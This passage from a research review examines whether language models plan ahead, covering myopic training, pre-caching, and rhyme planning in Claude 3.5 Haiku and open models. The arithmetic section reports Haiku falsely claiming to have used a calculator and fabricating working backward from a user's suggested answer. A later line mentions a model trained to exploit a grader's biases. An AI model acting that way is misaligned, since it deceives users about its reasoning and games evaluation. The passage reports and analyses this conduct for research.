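The table gives each model's loss divided by p, because only a fraction p of the positions require the sines. A model that always outputs zero gets 1.26.

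| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic models did little or no better than always outputting zero. The ordinary model still learned to compute a given sine when p was 0.01, even though there was about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions would need it.

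Linear probes recovered sin(10x_n) from the ordinary model's hidden state after the first layer, and the sines of the previous ten numbers after the second. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear correlation. In the earlier counting example, by contrast, the probe could do the computation itself.

This is clear evidence of pre-caching, but the model isn't planning. It has no options to choose between, because its inputs are random and its output at one position doesn't affect what comes next.

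Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, written in reverse and padded with zeros. The ordinary and myopic models could both multiply two four-digit numbers, and both almost always failed with two eight-digit numbers. When one number had four digits and the other had eight, the ordinary model was right 99 per cent of the time and the myopic model 26 per cent.

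They also trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. The extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which reached 99 per cent accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers. The myopic model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model uses the positions with zeros for intermediate calculations. Myopic training does not reward this, and the longer input makes it harder to find the digits that matter.

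### How much do models prepare when they predict ordinary text?

For ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of at most 64 tokens. They compared the models' average cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | What it can read at earlier positions | Cross-entropy |
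|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own hidden states, with training for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own hidden states, without training for later use | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | The hidden states of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | Nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, which means the myopic model typically gives the correct token about 11 per cent less probability than the ordinary model does. This gap is small compared with the benefit of access to earlier positions, which lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93. The myopic model therefore gets about 94 per cent of the benefit without any reward for preparing for later tokens.

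The locally myopic model gives an estimate of 0.02 for the local bonus. The ordinary model therefore seems to give up very little accuracy on the current prediction to improve later ones. The true bonus could be larger, because training may not have found the best possible weights.

When Wu and colleagues tested the models on text from books, the myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence but fell behind later in the sequence. We would expect this if the myopic model used all its capacity to predict the next token but later lacked information that the ordinary model had prepared. Preparation might matter more in texts much longer than 64 tokens.

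Wu and colleagues then compared ordinary and myopic training on eight language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in cross-entropy grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models and describe these models as "planning for the future" in a way that small ones cannot.

The trend is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Wu and colleagues started from Pythia models that had already had ordinary training and could have learned to pre-cache. They also used smaller batches for the larger models, so the largest model received eight times as many updates as the smallest, though with a lower learning rate. If myopic updates gradually remove pre-caching, these differences could affect the size of the gap. Even the largest model was small for 2024,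 so we can't tell from these runs how much today's largest models pre-cache.

### A third source of useful information

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a possibility that Wu and colleagues' two explanations leave out. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps predict the next token at one position, the model may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. They call this circuit sharing. For example, a model that learns to detect plural subjects in order to choose verbs may also represent the plural where no verb comes next. A later position can then use that representation, although the model didn't compute it for that purpose.

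A feature that is useless for predicting the current token but useful for later ones therefore does not by itself show pre-caching. Myopic training doesn't remove circuit sharing, so a myopic model can benefit from both circuit sharing and breadcrumbs.

Rofin and colleagues measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to particular features during training. One of their models learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented even squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next, though less well than the others. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to these representations, and circuit sharing probably contributed more. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model was preparing to predict moves by players who weren't trying to win.

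In another experiment, they trained small four-layer models on simple children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times GPT-2's, even though the models are much smaller, which seems to conflict with the idea that pre-caching grows with scale.

But the two experiments define myopic training differently. Attention has its own weights for reading earlier hidden states. Wu and colleagues let later losses train these weights, while the method Rofin and colleagues describe does not. Their myopic models may therefore have been worse at reading the past, as well as at preparing for the future. They also trained for only 1,000 steps. The sizes of the two gaps are not comparable, although both experiments show that a model does worse when later losses can't shape its earlier hidden states.

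In the stories, probes found parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple grammar did not seem to require pre-caching. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far through the story a token was.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used another method for Gemma 2, a model from Google with two billion parameters in the version they studied. They removed one feature at a time and measured the change d_j in the model's prediction of each later token j. If they removed the feature at position i, its score was

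Q = Σ_{j > i+1} d_j / d_{i+1}.

A high Q means the feature mostly affects tokens after the next one. The features with the highest and lowest Q were often related to code or the formal structure of a text.

They then trained linear maps, much like the probes in *Future Lens*, to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. High-Q features tended to contribute less to these predictions than low-Q features. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It suggests that probes can read later tokens mainly because of features that also help predict the next one. But it doesn't show that pre-caching is rare, because high-Q features still affect the model's later predictions even if a linear map makes little use of them.

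*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a related experiment that blocked gradients between groups of layers but not between positions. The later groups barely improved on the first group's prediction. Each group learned to predict the next token itself and did little to prepare useful features for the groups after it. As in Wu and colleagues' synthetic task, earlier computations mostly did not learn to help later ones when training did not reward them for it. However, blocking gradients between groups of layers hurt performance less in models with 400 million parameters than in those with 125 million, so the Pythia trend may not apply to every kind of preparation.

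### Why even a large gap would concern text

Every ℓ_j is a loss on a token, so an off-diagonal term rewards an early computation only for making a later token easier to predict. A gap ten times as large as GPT-2's would show much more preparation for later tokens, but it would not show a preference about what happens in the world.

Under teacher forcing, the later tokens are already fixed. Let s be a training document, q the distribution that documents come from, and ℓ(s, θ) the total loss on s. If the model could influence which documents it had to predict, q would depend on θ, and the gradient of the average loss would be

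E_{s∼q_θ}[∇_θ ℓ(s, θ)] + E_{s∼q_θ}[ℓ(s, θ) ∇_θ log q_θ(s)].

The left-hand term rewards better predictions of the documents the model gets. The right-hand term rewards changes in which documents it gets, such as making predictable documents more common. When the training data are a fixed collection of human writing, q does not depend on θ, so the right-hand term is zero. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training "consequence-blind" when the data do not depend on what the model does.

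Suppose a training document contains a hotel guest's letter asking for a deposit back, followed by the owner's reply, "I have returned your deposit." The off-diagonal terms can train the model to prepare for "returned" while it is still processing the letter. To do this well, the model may learn a lot about which letters persuade which owners, and so about the link between text and outcomes.

But the owner's reply is already in the document, so the model can't change "kept" to "returned" by predicting a more persuasive letter than the one the guest wrote. Predicting such a letter would raise the model's loss on the letter and leave the reply the same. Training rewards the model for storing information that helps it predict the reply, but not for changing the reply.

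An ordinary language model may still predict the next token slightly less accurately because it uses some of its capacity to prepare for predicting later tokens. This is different from deliberately writing a token that will make the rest of the text easier to predict, which teacher forcing does not reward.

The myopia gap doesn't measure planning towards a word either. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model represents "accountant" before it writes "an". This representation helps the model choose between "a" and "an" as the next token, so training on the diagonal terms alone can reinforce the representation. A myopic model could therefore learn to plan towards "accountant". A model can also pre-cache without planning towards anything, as the ordinary model does in the sine task.

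Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to understand, because everything they compute serves to predict the next token. They might well be easier to understand, but a myopic model can still write a letter that manipulates its reader by predicting one word at a time.

An ordinary language model could still have outcome targets. The argument is about what this kind of training rewards, and a model might learn something that training did not specifically reward. Many models also go through later training that does reward outcomes. The post by janus adds that training is no longer consequence-blind when the training data include text written by AI. Even then, the text is fixed during each update, so the right-hand term is still missing from the computed gradient. A model could influence what its successors learn, but ordinary next-token training would not directly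 reward it for doing so.

### Teacher forcing can also discourage looking ahead in text

Teacher forcing can make it harder for a model to learn to prepare for later tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point, and each point has a number. The prompt lists the links between points in random order, names the centre and the end of one path, and asks for the whole path. If the centre is 5 and the end is 9, the answer might be 5, 18, 40, 9.

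The only hard step is choosing 18, which the model can do by tracing the links back from 9 to 40 and from 40 to 18. But during training it is given the correct 18 before it has to predict 40, so it can look up which number follows 18. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

Once the model has learned this shortcut, the loss on the later numbers is close to zero, so the off-diagonal terms from those numbers provide little training signal at the earlier positions. Only the loss on 18 still rewards tracing the path backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is very weak because the model gets no credit for doing part of the search correctly. If the search takes l steps with c possible operations at each step, the learner may have to try about c^l combinations.

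The researchers tested transformers and Mamba, a different type of network. With d paths to choose from, the models found the right one about one time in d, no better than guessing. When the researchers started a model on a random path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. The models did much better when they learned to write the path backwards, because every step was then a simple look-up. Some also succeeded on easier puzzles when the researchers hid the earlier parts of the answer during training.

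Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A model that always sees the earlier chapters might learn to write a plausible resolution without learning to set one up. They didn't test this. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) repeats the point that crucial early tokens get too little training signal, and adds that a wrong choice there can lead to further errors when the model continues from its own output.

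*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes the broader conclusion. Small changes made the puzzle learnable with ordinary teacher forcing, at least with a few short paths. These included sometimes naming a point partway along the path instead of its end, and mixing paths of different lengths. Both changes give the model shorter searches to learn from, and they work even though the Clever Hans cheat is still available.

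Frydenlund also argues that the hard part is tracing the links, not planning. In one experiment, models first had to match the start of each path with its end. They could often name the correct start but couldn't trace the path to its matching end, even though tracing it required no choice between paths.

None of Frydenlund's changes worked well as the paths became longer or more numerous. When Frydenlund tried naming points partway along the path under conditions closer to the original experiment, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. So next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, but it can fail to do so when the text offers an easier way to predict most of the tokens.

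Unlike the sine task, this puzzle requires a choice, because the model has to pick a first number that leads to the goal through the later ones. But the goal is a number in the prompt, and whether the answer is correct depends only on the links listed there. So even a model that solves the puzzle every time has a target in the text.

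## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

A language model could write the second line of a couplet by choosing each word to follow well from the words before it, and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could choose the rhyme first and then find words that lead up to it. Both methods might produce the same couplet, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to find out which method it uses.

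The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, choosing the most probable token at each step, continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected to find two processes shaping the choice of the last word, one favouring words that made sense there and another favouring words that rhymed.

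### A more readable copy of the model

Besides attention, a transformer has blocks of artificial neurons that process the information at each position. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates the neurons using 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many are easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers labeled a feature by reading passages in which it is active.

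The copy doesn't match the original model exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference. They can't interpret these terms. They also take the attention patterns directly from the original model and don't try to explain them.

They then draw an attribution graph. Each node is a feature at a particular token, and each edge shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another feature's activation or an output token's probability. They remove the nodes and edges that contribute little, and they group related features by hand.

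The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or add features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Their method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

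### From "it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph backwards from "rabbit" and found important parts of it at the newline token after "grab it", before the second line began. Features active at "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features at the newline for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the newline then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

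A model trained on text has no recordings of these sounds to learn from. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a study of Meta's Llama 3.2, proposes that such models store information about pronunciation with each token, and notes that the Haiku study did not examine this closely.

The newline is a convenient place to store the candidate rhymes because every position in the second line can attend to it. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information stored at newlines and punctuation marks. For example, features for a harmful request were often active at the newline after the user's message.

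The first graph shows only forward planning. The researchers made a second graph for "like", three words before "rabbit". In it, the same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is an easy way to link a hungry man to a rabbit. If the graph is right, this is backward planning, because the model chose "like" partly to make "rabbit" fit.

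### Changing the planned word

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". The earlier words changed too, with wording that suited "habit" replacing "like". When they also added a "green" feature found in another poem, the line ended in "green".

The researchers then repeated the "green" intervention at each token in turn. It affected the last word only when they applied it at the newline. If the feature simply made "green" more likely soon afterwards, we would expect the intervention to work at least as well near the end of the line. The result is more consistent with the graph, in which information about the planned word passes from the newline to later positions.

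To test this beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "green" and "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For instance, a line about moonlight ended with a meadow's "verdant green". The model usually built a reasonable sentence around the new word, but in a poem about a bot named Claude it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green".

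The researchers list a line ending in "a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit". The feature may therefore represent the animal as much as the word, and the 70 per cent may include a few lines that end in a related word instead of the target word.

The injected words often spoiled the rhyme. Haiku wrote towards "green", for example, even though it does not rhyme with "light" or "grab it". This suggests that the model uses the rhyme to pick candidates at the newline and then writes towards whichever word is there, without checking again that it rhymes. But the injection could also have been strong enough to override such a check.

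Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since confirmed the result for Haiku with a different method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. They applied this to the carrot couplet, mainly in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the hidden state at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt the hidden state from the edited description. When they replaced the original state in Claude 3.5 Haiku with this one, the model consistently wrote "mouse".

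The same replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6. A gentler version added only the difference between the two rebuilt states. It made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may be spread over several tokens, or may matter more at a layer they did not alter.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clearer example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a first line ending in "night", the model planned "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the model kept the rhyme and also changed the word before it to fit. Results from open models are more mixed. Of those tested in *Where's the Plan?*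 (Ma and Rui, 2026), only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline.

### How often does Haiku write this way?

If Haiku had improvised the carrot couplet, changing a representation of "rabbit" at the newline should not have affected its choice of "like". The experiments are therefore strong evidence that, in this couplet, the model represented possible last words in advance and used them to choose earlier words. This evidence is much stronger than that from the probing studies, which often found information about later words without showing that the model used it.

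But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the replacement model may have no feature for some planned words, so they would miss the plan, or that Haiku may sometimes write a line without planning its last word. The injections don't distinguish between these explanations, because they show that Haiku can usually write towards a word the researchers place at the newline, but not how often it places one there itself.

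Although Haiku can prepare a rhyme several words ahead, it seems to improvise in another task from the same study. A user asked it to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". The model wrote "BOMB", but the graph showed no earlier representation of the whole word. Instead, separate groups of features each promoted a letter or two. The model also had about a 10 per cent chance of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH", as we might expect if it was assembling letters without a target word.

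### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found another case of backward planning in arithmetic. They asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't directly compute such a cosine. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave 0.8 as the intermediate value, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the 5 led to features for dividing 4 by 5, and these promoted the digit 8. The model worked backward from the suggested answer to get the intermediate value, then presented that value as a step toward the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

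With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 could also have been a rough but honest estimate. The researchers therefore changed the suggested answer, and each time Haiku's written working ended at the new suggestion. They also varied the suggestion on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can find by taking the square root of 64. There, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though sometimes after second-guessing itself.

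This example is in some ways closer to everyday worries about AI than the poem, because the model's written reasoning misleads the reader about where the answer came from. Anthropic describes that reasoning as an argument "designed to agree with the user". This could mean that the model selects a number to match the one in the prompt, which is a text target because anyone can check the match by comparing the answer with the prompt. It could also mean that the model selects the number because it would please the user, which is an outcome target. The experiment shows that the suggested number determines the model's working, but it involved no user who could be pleased or annoyed by the result.

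Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why Haiku used the suggestion at all. They conjecture that features for sycophancy might be involved, but they could not show this with their graphs, which take the attention patterns as given and omit what caused the model to attend to the suggestion.

### Why next-word prediction could teach backward planning

Training a model to predict the next word plausibly teaches it to choose words for the sake of a later one, because the people whose writing it learns to predict do the same. A poet who wants to end a line on "rabbit" chooses earlier words that allow that ending, so a model that can predict the rhyme can better predict those earlier words.

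Let x be the first line, y₁, y₂, … the words of the second line, and r its last word. The probability of the word at place t is

P(y_t | x, y_{<t}) = Σ_r P(r | x, y_{<t}) · P(y_t | x, y_{<t}, r),

where y_{<t} stands for the words of the second line so far. On the right, we consider each possible last word, ask how likely it is, and ask how likely the next word would be if the poet were heading for it.

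Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "His hunger was" a poet heading for "rabbit" writes "like" 40 per cent of the time, and a poet heading for "habit" does so 2 per cent of the time. A model that gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3 will give "like" a probability of

0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.286.

A model that does not use the coming rhyme might give "like" a probability of only 3 per cent after such phrases. If the next word is "like", that model's loss is 3.51, compared with 1.25 for a model that predicts the rhyme in advance. Training would favour the model that predicts the rhyme, without ever rewarding it for finishing a good poem.

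The equation holds for any two words in any text, so it would also be true of a poet who improvised. But an improvising poet chooses "like" without having a last word in mind, so a model could predict "like" just as well without guessing the last word. Guessing the last word helps when the poet's choice of "like" depended on that word.

A model that has learned to predict poets who choose a rhyme before writing the line can also write like them, and its choice of earlier words, such as "like", will depend on the rhymes it predicts. When researchers removed "rabbit" from Claude 3.5 Haiku's candidate rhymes, the probabilities for the earlier words shifted towards those of a poet planning to end on "habit".

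Lindsey and colleagues argue that Haiku is "not simply predicting its own future output", because it represents several possible rhymes, and steering it towards one of them changes what it writes. This is a good reply to the claim that the "rabbit" features are a passive forecast with no effect on the line, but it does not count against the explanation from human poets. When the text leaves a poet's intended rhyme uncertain, a model that predicts the poet well should represent several candidates, and these should affect its predictions for the words in between. Backward planning and good prediction of an author who plans would both produce the pattern in the graph, and they may be two descriptions of the same computation.

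The explanation also fits what we know about training, which could produce this representation in two ways. Haiku represents "rabbit" at the newline, where the next word is "His". If knowing the rhyme helps to predict "His", training on that word alone could reinforce the representation. If it helps only with words from "like" onwards, the representation is pre-caching. The Haiku study can't show which of these happened, because it examines only the trained model.

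A similar explanation may work for the arithmetic. People who already know the answer to a problem sometimes adjust their working until it gives that answer, and some of that working ends up in the training data. Anthropic suggests that Claude learns to explain maths by simulating explanations that people have written. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, but its graph showed one group of features estimating the sum while another worked out the last digit.

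This explains how next-word training could produce backward planning, but nobody has shown that it did so in Haiku. Anthropic trained Haiku further after the next-word phase, and this later training may have created or strengthened the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues list how planning emerges during training as an open question. One way to test the explanation would be to train two small models, one on couplets by writers who chose their rhymes first and the other on couplets by writers who improvised. If the explanation is correct, backward planning should be much stronger in the first model.

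### Is "rabbit" a goal in the world?

Lindsey and colleagues write that models use representations of their goals to select "goal-maximizing behavior". In its account of the "green" experiment, Anthropic writes that Claude can change its approach "when the intended outcome changes". In the poem, the goal and the outcome are both the last word of a line. This is a reasonable use of the words, but it does not imply that the model was trying to bring about anything beyond the line.

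In the "green" experiment, the researchers altered a feature that stands for a word, let the model finish the line and checked the last word. We can describe the target as a score g(y) that is 1 if the line y ends in "green" and 0 otherwise. Like the labels in the probing studies, this score depends only on the text, so the experiment could not show whether the model's choice of words depended on how a reader would respond.

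Haiku might still have been aiming at an effect on the reader, such as choosing "rabbit" because a rabbit would be amusing. That aim would have affected the choice between "rabbit" and "habit". Both rhyme with "grab it", so something other than the rhyme must have decided between them. The word "carrot" in the first line is enough to explain the choice, since carrots and rabbits often appear together in text, but the experiments don't rule out a further reason.

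The interventions could not have revealed whether the model was aiming for an outcome in the world. When the researchers suppress "rabbit" or inject "green", they interfere with the model's choice of last word and then observe how it builds a line around the result. They learn a lot about how a planned word shapes the words before it. But such an aim would have affected which word the model planned, and the researchers overrode that choice.

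A target outcome might also be harder to find in the model than a planned word. Haiku seems to represent alternative rhymes with separate features, several of which can be active at once. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent more complex plans, and ask how features might combine to do so. The "rabbit" feature is easy to recognise because it is active on passages that contain the word. A writer can describe an outcome such as "the hotel owner returns the deposit" in many different ways, and it may have no feature of its own.

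Some newer methods are also designed to find text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began training their describer on summaries of what a language model would use to predict the next words, so we should expect its descriptions to be mostly about what comes next. The method used on Sonnet 4.5 identifies each representation by a word it makes the model more likely to produce. Neither method is limited to planned words, and the features in the Haiku study can represent many other things. Lindsey and colleagues found, for example, features for an automatic grader's biases in a model trained to score well with that grader. But when a method describes hidden states by the words they lead to, a plan for a word will be much easier to recognise than a plan for the word's effects.

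## Do other language models plan towards a word, and how far ahead?

Only Anthropic can inspect the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have looked for planned rhymes in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of these models can carry a rhyme or an answer from the prompt to the place where they write it. Researchers disagree about whether the rhyme or answer also influences the words in between so that they lead up to it.

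### Three tests of planning towards a word

Hanna and Ameisen say that latent planning requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that fit the later word.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms a little more loosely. There, the representation need only encode some property of the later word, such as its rhyme, and backward planning is any use of that representation to produce the words leading up to the later one. The paper calls the planning successful if the representation affects the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

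Suppose a model would normally end a line with the rhyme r, after the words m. A researcher alters its hidden state to favour a different rhyme, r′, and the model writes m′ instead of m. The researcher can then check three things:

- whether the line ends in r′
- whether m′ differs from m
- whether P(r′ | m′) > P(r′ | m), which means that the new words lead up to the new rhyme better than the old ones did

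A change from m to m′ is weak evidence of backward planning by itself, because almost any disturbance of the hidden state can change a few words. The real test is whether the inequality holds, and the studies disagree on whether it does.

### An article that depends on the noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Alibaba's Qwen-3 models write "an" before nouns such as "accountant", which requires looking only one word past the next token. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Accuracy on nouns that need "an" rose with model size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of them right.

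Hanna and Ameisen not only removed the features for the planned noun but also raised them to five times their normal strength in sentences where a model had wrongly favoured "a". Raising them made "an" much more likely, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters, while raising randomly chosen features did not. Neither removing nor raising the features had much effect for nouns that take "a". Since "a" is far more common, a model may produce it by default and need the noun's features only when the noun takes "an".

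The "accountant" feature seems to work mostly through later features that promote the right article, rather than by resembling the model's internal vector for "an" and promoting it directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, boosting this one now did harm as often as good. The larger models also passed a test that doesn't fit well with the idea that a model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they wrote "is", to agree with the coming "1".

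The smaller models could do this subtraction but could not yet use the answer one word early to choose the verb, so they still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number of dogs, but the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to agree with the verb, which kept the sentence grammatical but made the count wrong.

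This ability did not extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no Qwen-3 model got more than 60 per cent of the "la" nouns right, and altering the planning features had little effect.

Maar and colleagues found similar behaviour in all 23 of the open models they tested, which had between one and 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?" and altered the hidden state near the end of the question to favour "elephant" or "whale". The models became more likely to give the favoured answer and to write the article that goes with it. Maar and colleagues measured whether an article became more common, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model usually chose the right article, so their finding an effect in smaller models is not surprising.

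They also tried a version of the dog question on Gemma3 27B, one of Google's open models, in which four of seven keys were lost. When they altered the hidden state at the question mark to favour the answer "1", the model wrote "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When they instead typed "is" into the prompt themselves, it never wrote "1". The altered state must therefore have affected the number directly, not just through the verb. This was their most striking prompt, and the average effect was much smaller.

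### Qwen-3 finds its rhymes late

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and asked the Qwen-3 models to complete each couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time.

Unlike Haiku, the model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line. The model retrieved the rhyme sound from there and used it to choose the last word. When the researchers boosted these features early in the second line, the model rhymed more than two words too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

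To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the next line on the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, given that the models produced the ordinary rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time. The words earlier in the line also changed, by more than random variation between completions would explain.

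But the new words did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions of the line and asked the model to supply it while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with both versions. When they gave it the altered line without steering, it produced the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

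The researchers did find some preparation over shorter distances. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active before the model reached that word. When they boosted such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase to suit the word, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the altered stories contained the word, prepared for it in their wording and made sense.

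### Changing the rhyme at a single token

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method that does not depend on finding features. They collected first lines from ten groups of rhyming words and averaged the hidden states at one token near the end of the line. To steer a model from the "-ing" group to the "-ight" group, they added the vector

s = 1.5 × (h̄_ight − h̄_ing),

where h̄ is the average hidden state for a group. They added it at only one token and then left the model to write the line.

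After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the steering vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced a correct rhyme.

The method worked in every model when the researchers added the vector at the last word of the first line. They take this as evidence of forward planning, but a model that improvises, looking back for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of its own line, could respond in the same way. The hidden state at that last word has to represent the sound of the word "wing" itself. If the researchers change this to the sound of "light", the improvising model will also write a word that rhymes with "light".

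Their test of the words in between is more informative. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the last word of each, and had the same model complete the line without seeing the first one. If the model had written the line to lead up to a rhyme, it should often produce that rhyme again, even with no first line to rhyme with. All 23 models did so more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared. The models completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original rhyme.

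In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect to two attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. One of their couplets begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Partway through the second line, the model would normally continue with "every trick", but steering towards "-ain" made "sun and rain" the more likely continuation. The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for "sun" and "every", the first words of the two phrases. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

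| Condition | Score for "sun" minus score for "every" | Odds of "sun" over "every" |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 | 1 to 13 |
| Two heads altered | 4.61 | 100 to 1 |
| Full steering | 5.48 | 240 to 1 |

The two heads account for (4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60), or 89 per cent, of the change. In the other three couplets, they account for 59, 66 and 93 per cent. Four couplets is a small sample. But since "sun" and "every" are not rhyme words, the heads carry information about the rhyme that affects the words leading up to it.

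These results concern rhyme sounds more than planned words. To look for a specific planned word, the researchers tried to switch the ending between "light" and "night". These words rhyme, so changing the rhyme sound is not enough to replace one with the other. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Planning for a particular word, which Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, seems weaker in these models.

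### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Haiku represented the planned word at the newline between the two lines. The newline is a better place to look for a plan than the last word of the first line, because it has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes effectively at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the hidden state at the newline, and compared them with probes at the first token of the second line. The newline probes were clearly better in the largest model of each family. In the Gemma-3 models, their accuracy advantage grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

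They then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While a model completed the "fright" version, they replaced its hidden states at one token with those from the "fear" version and recorded how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results when they replaced the states at every layer.

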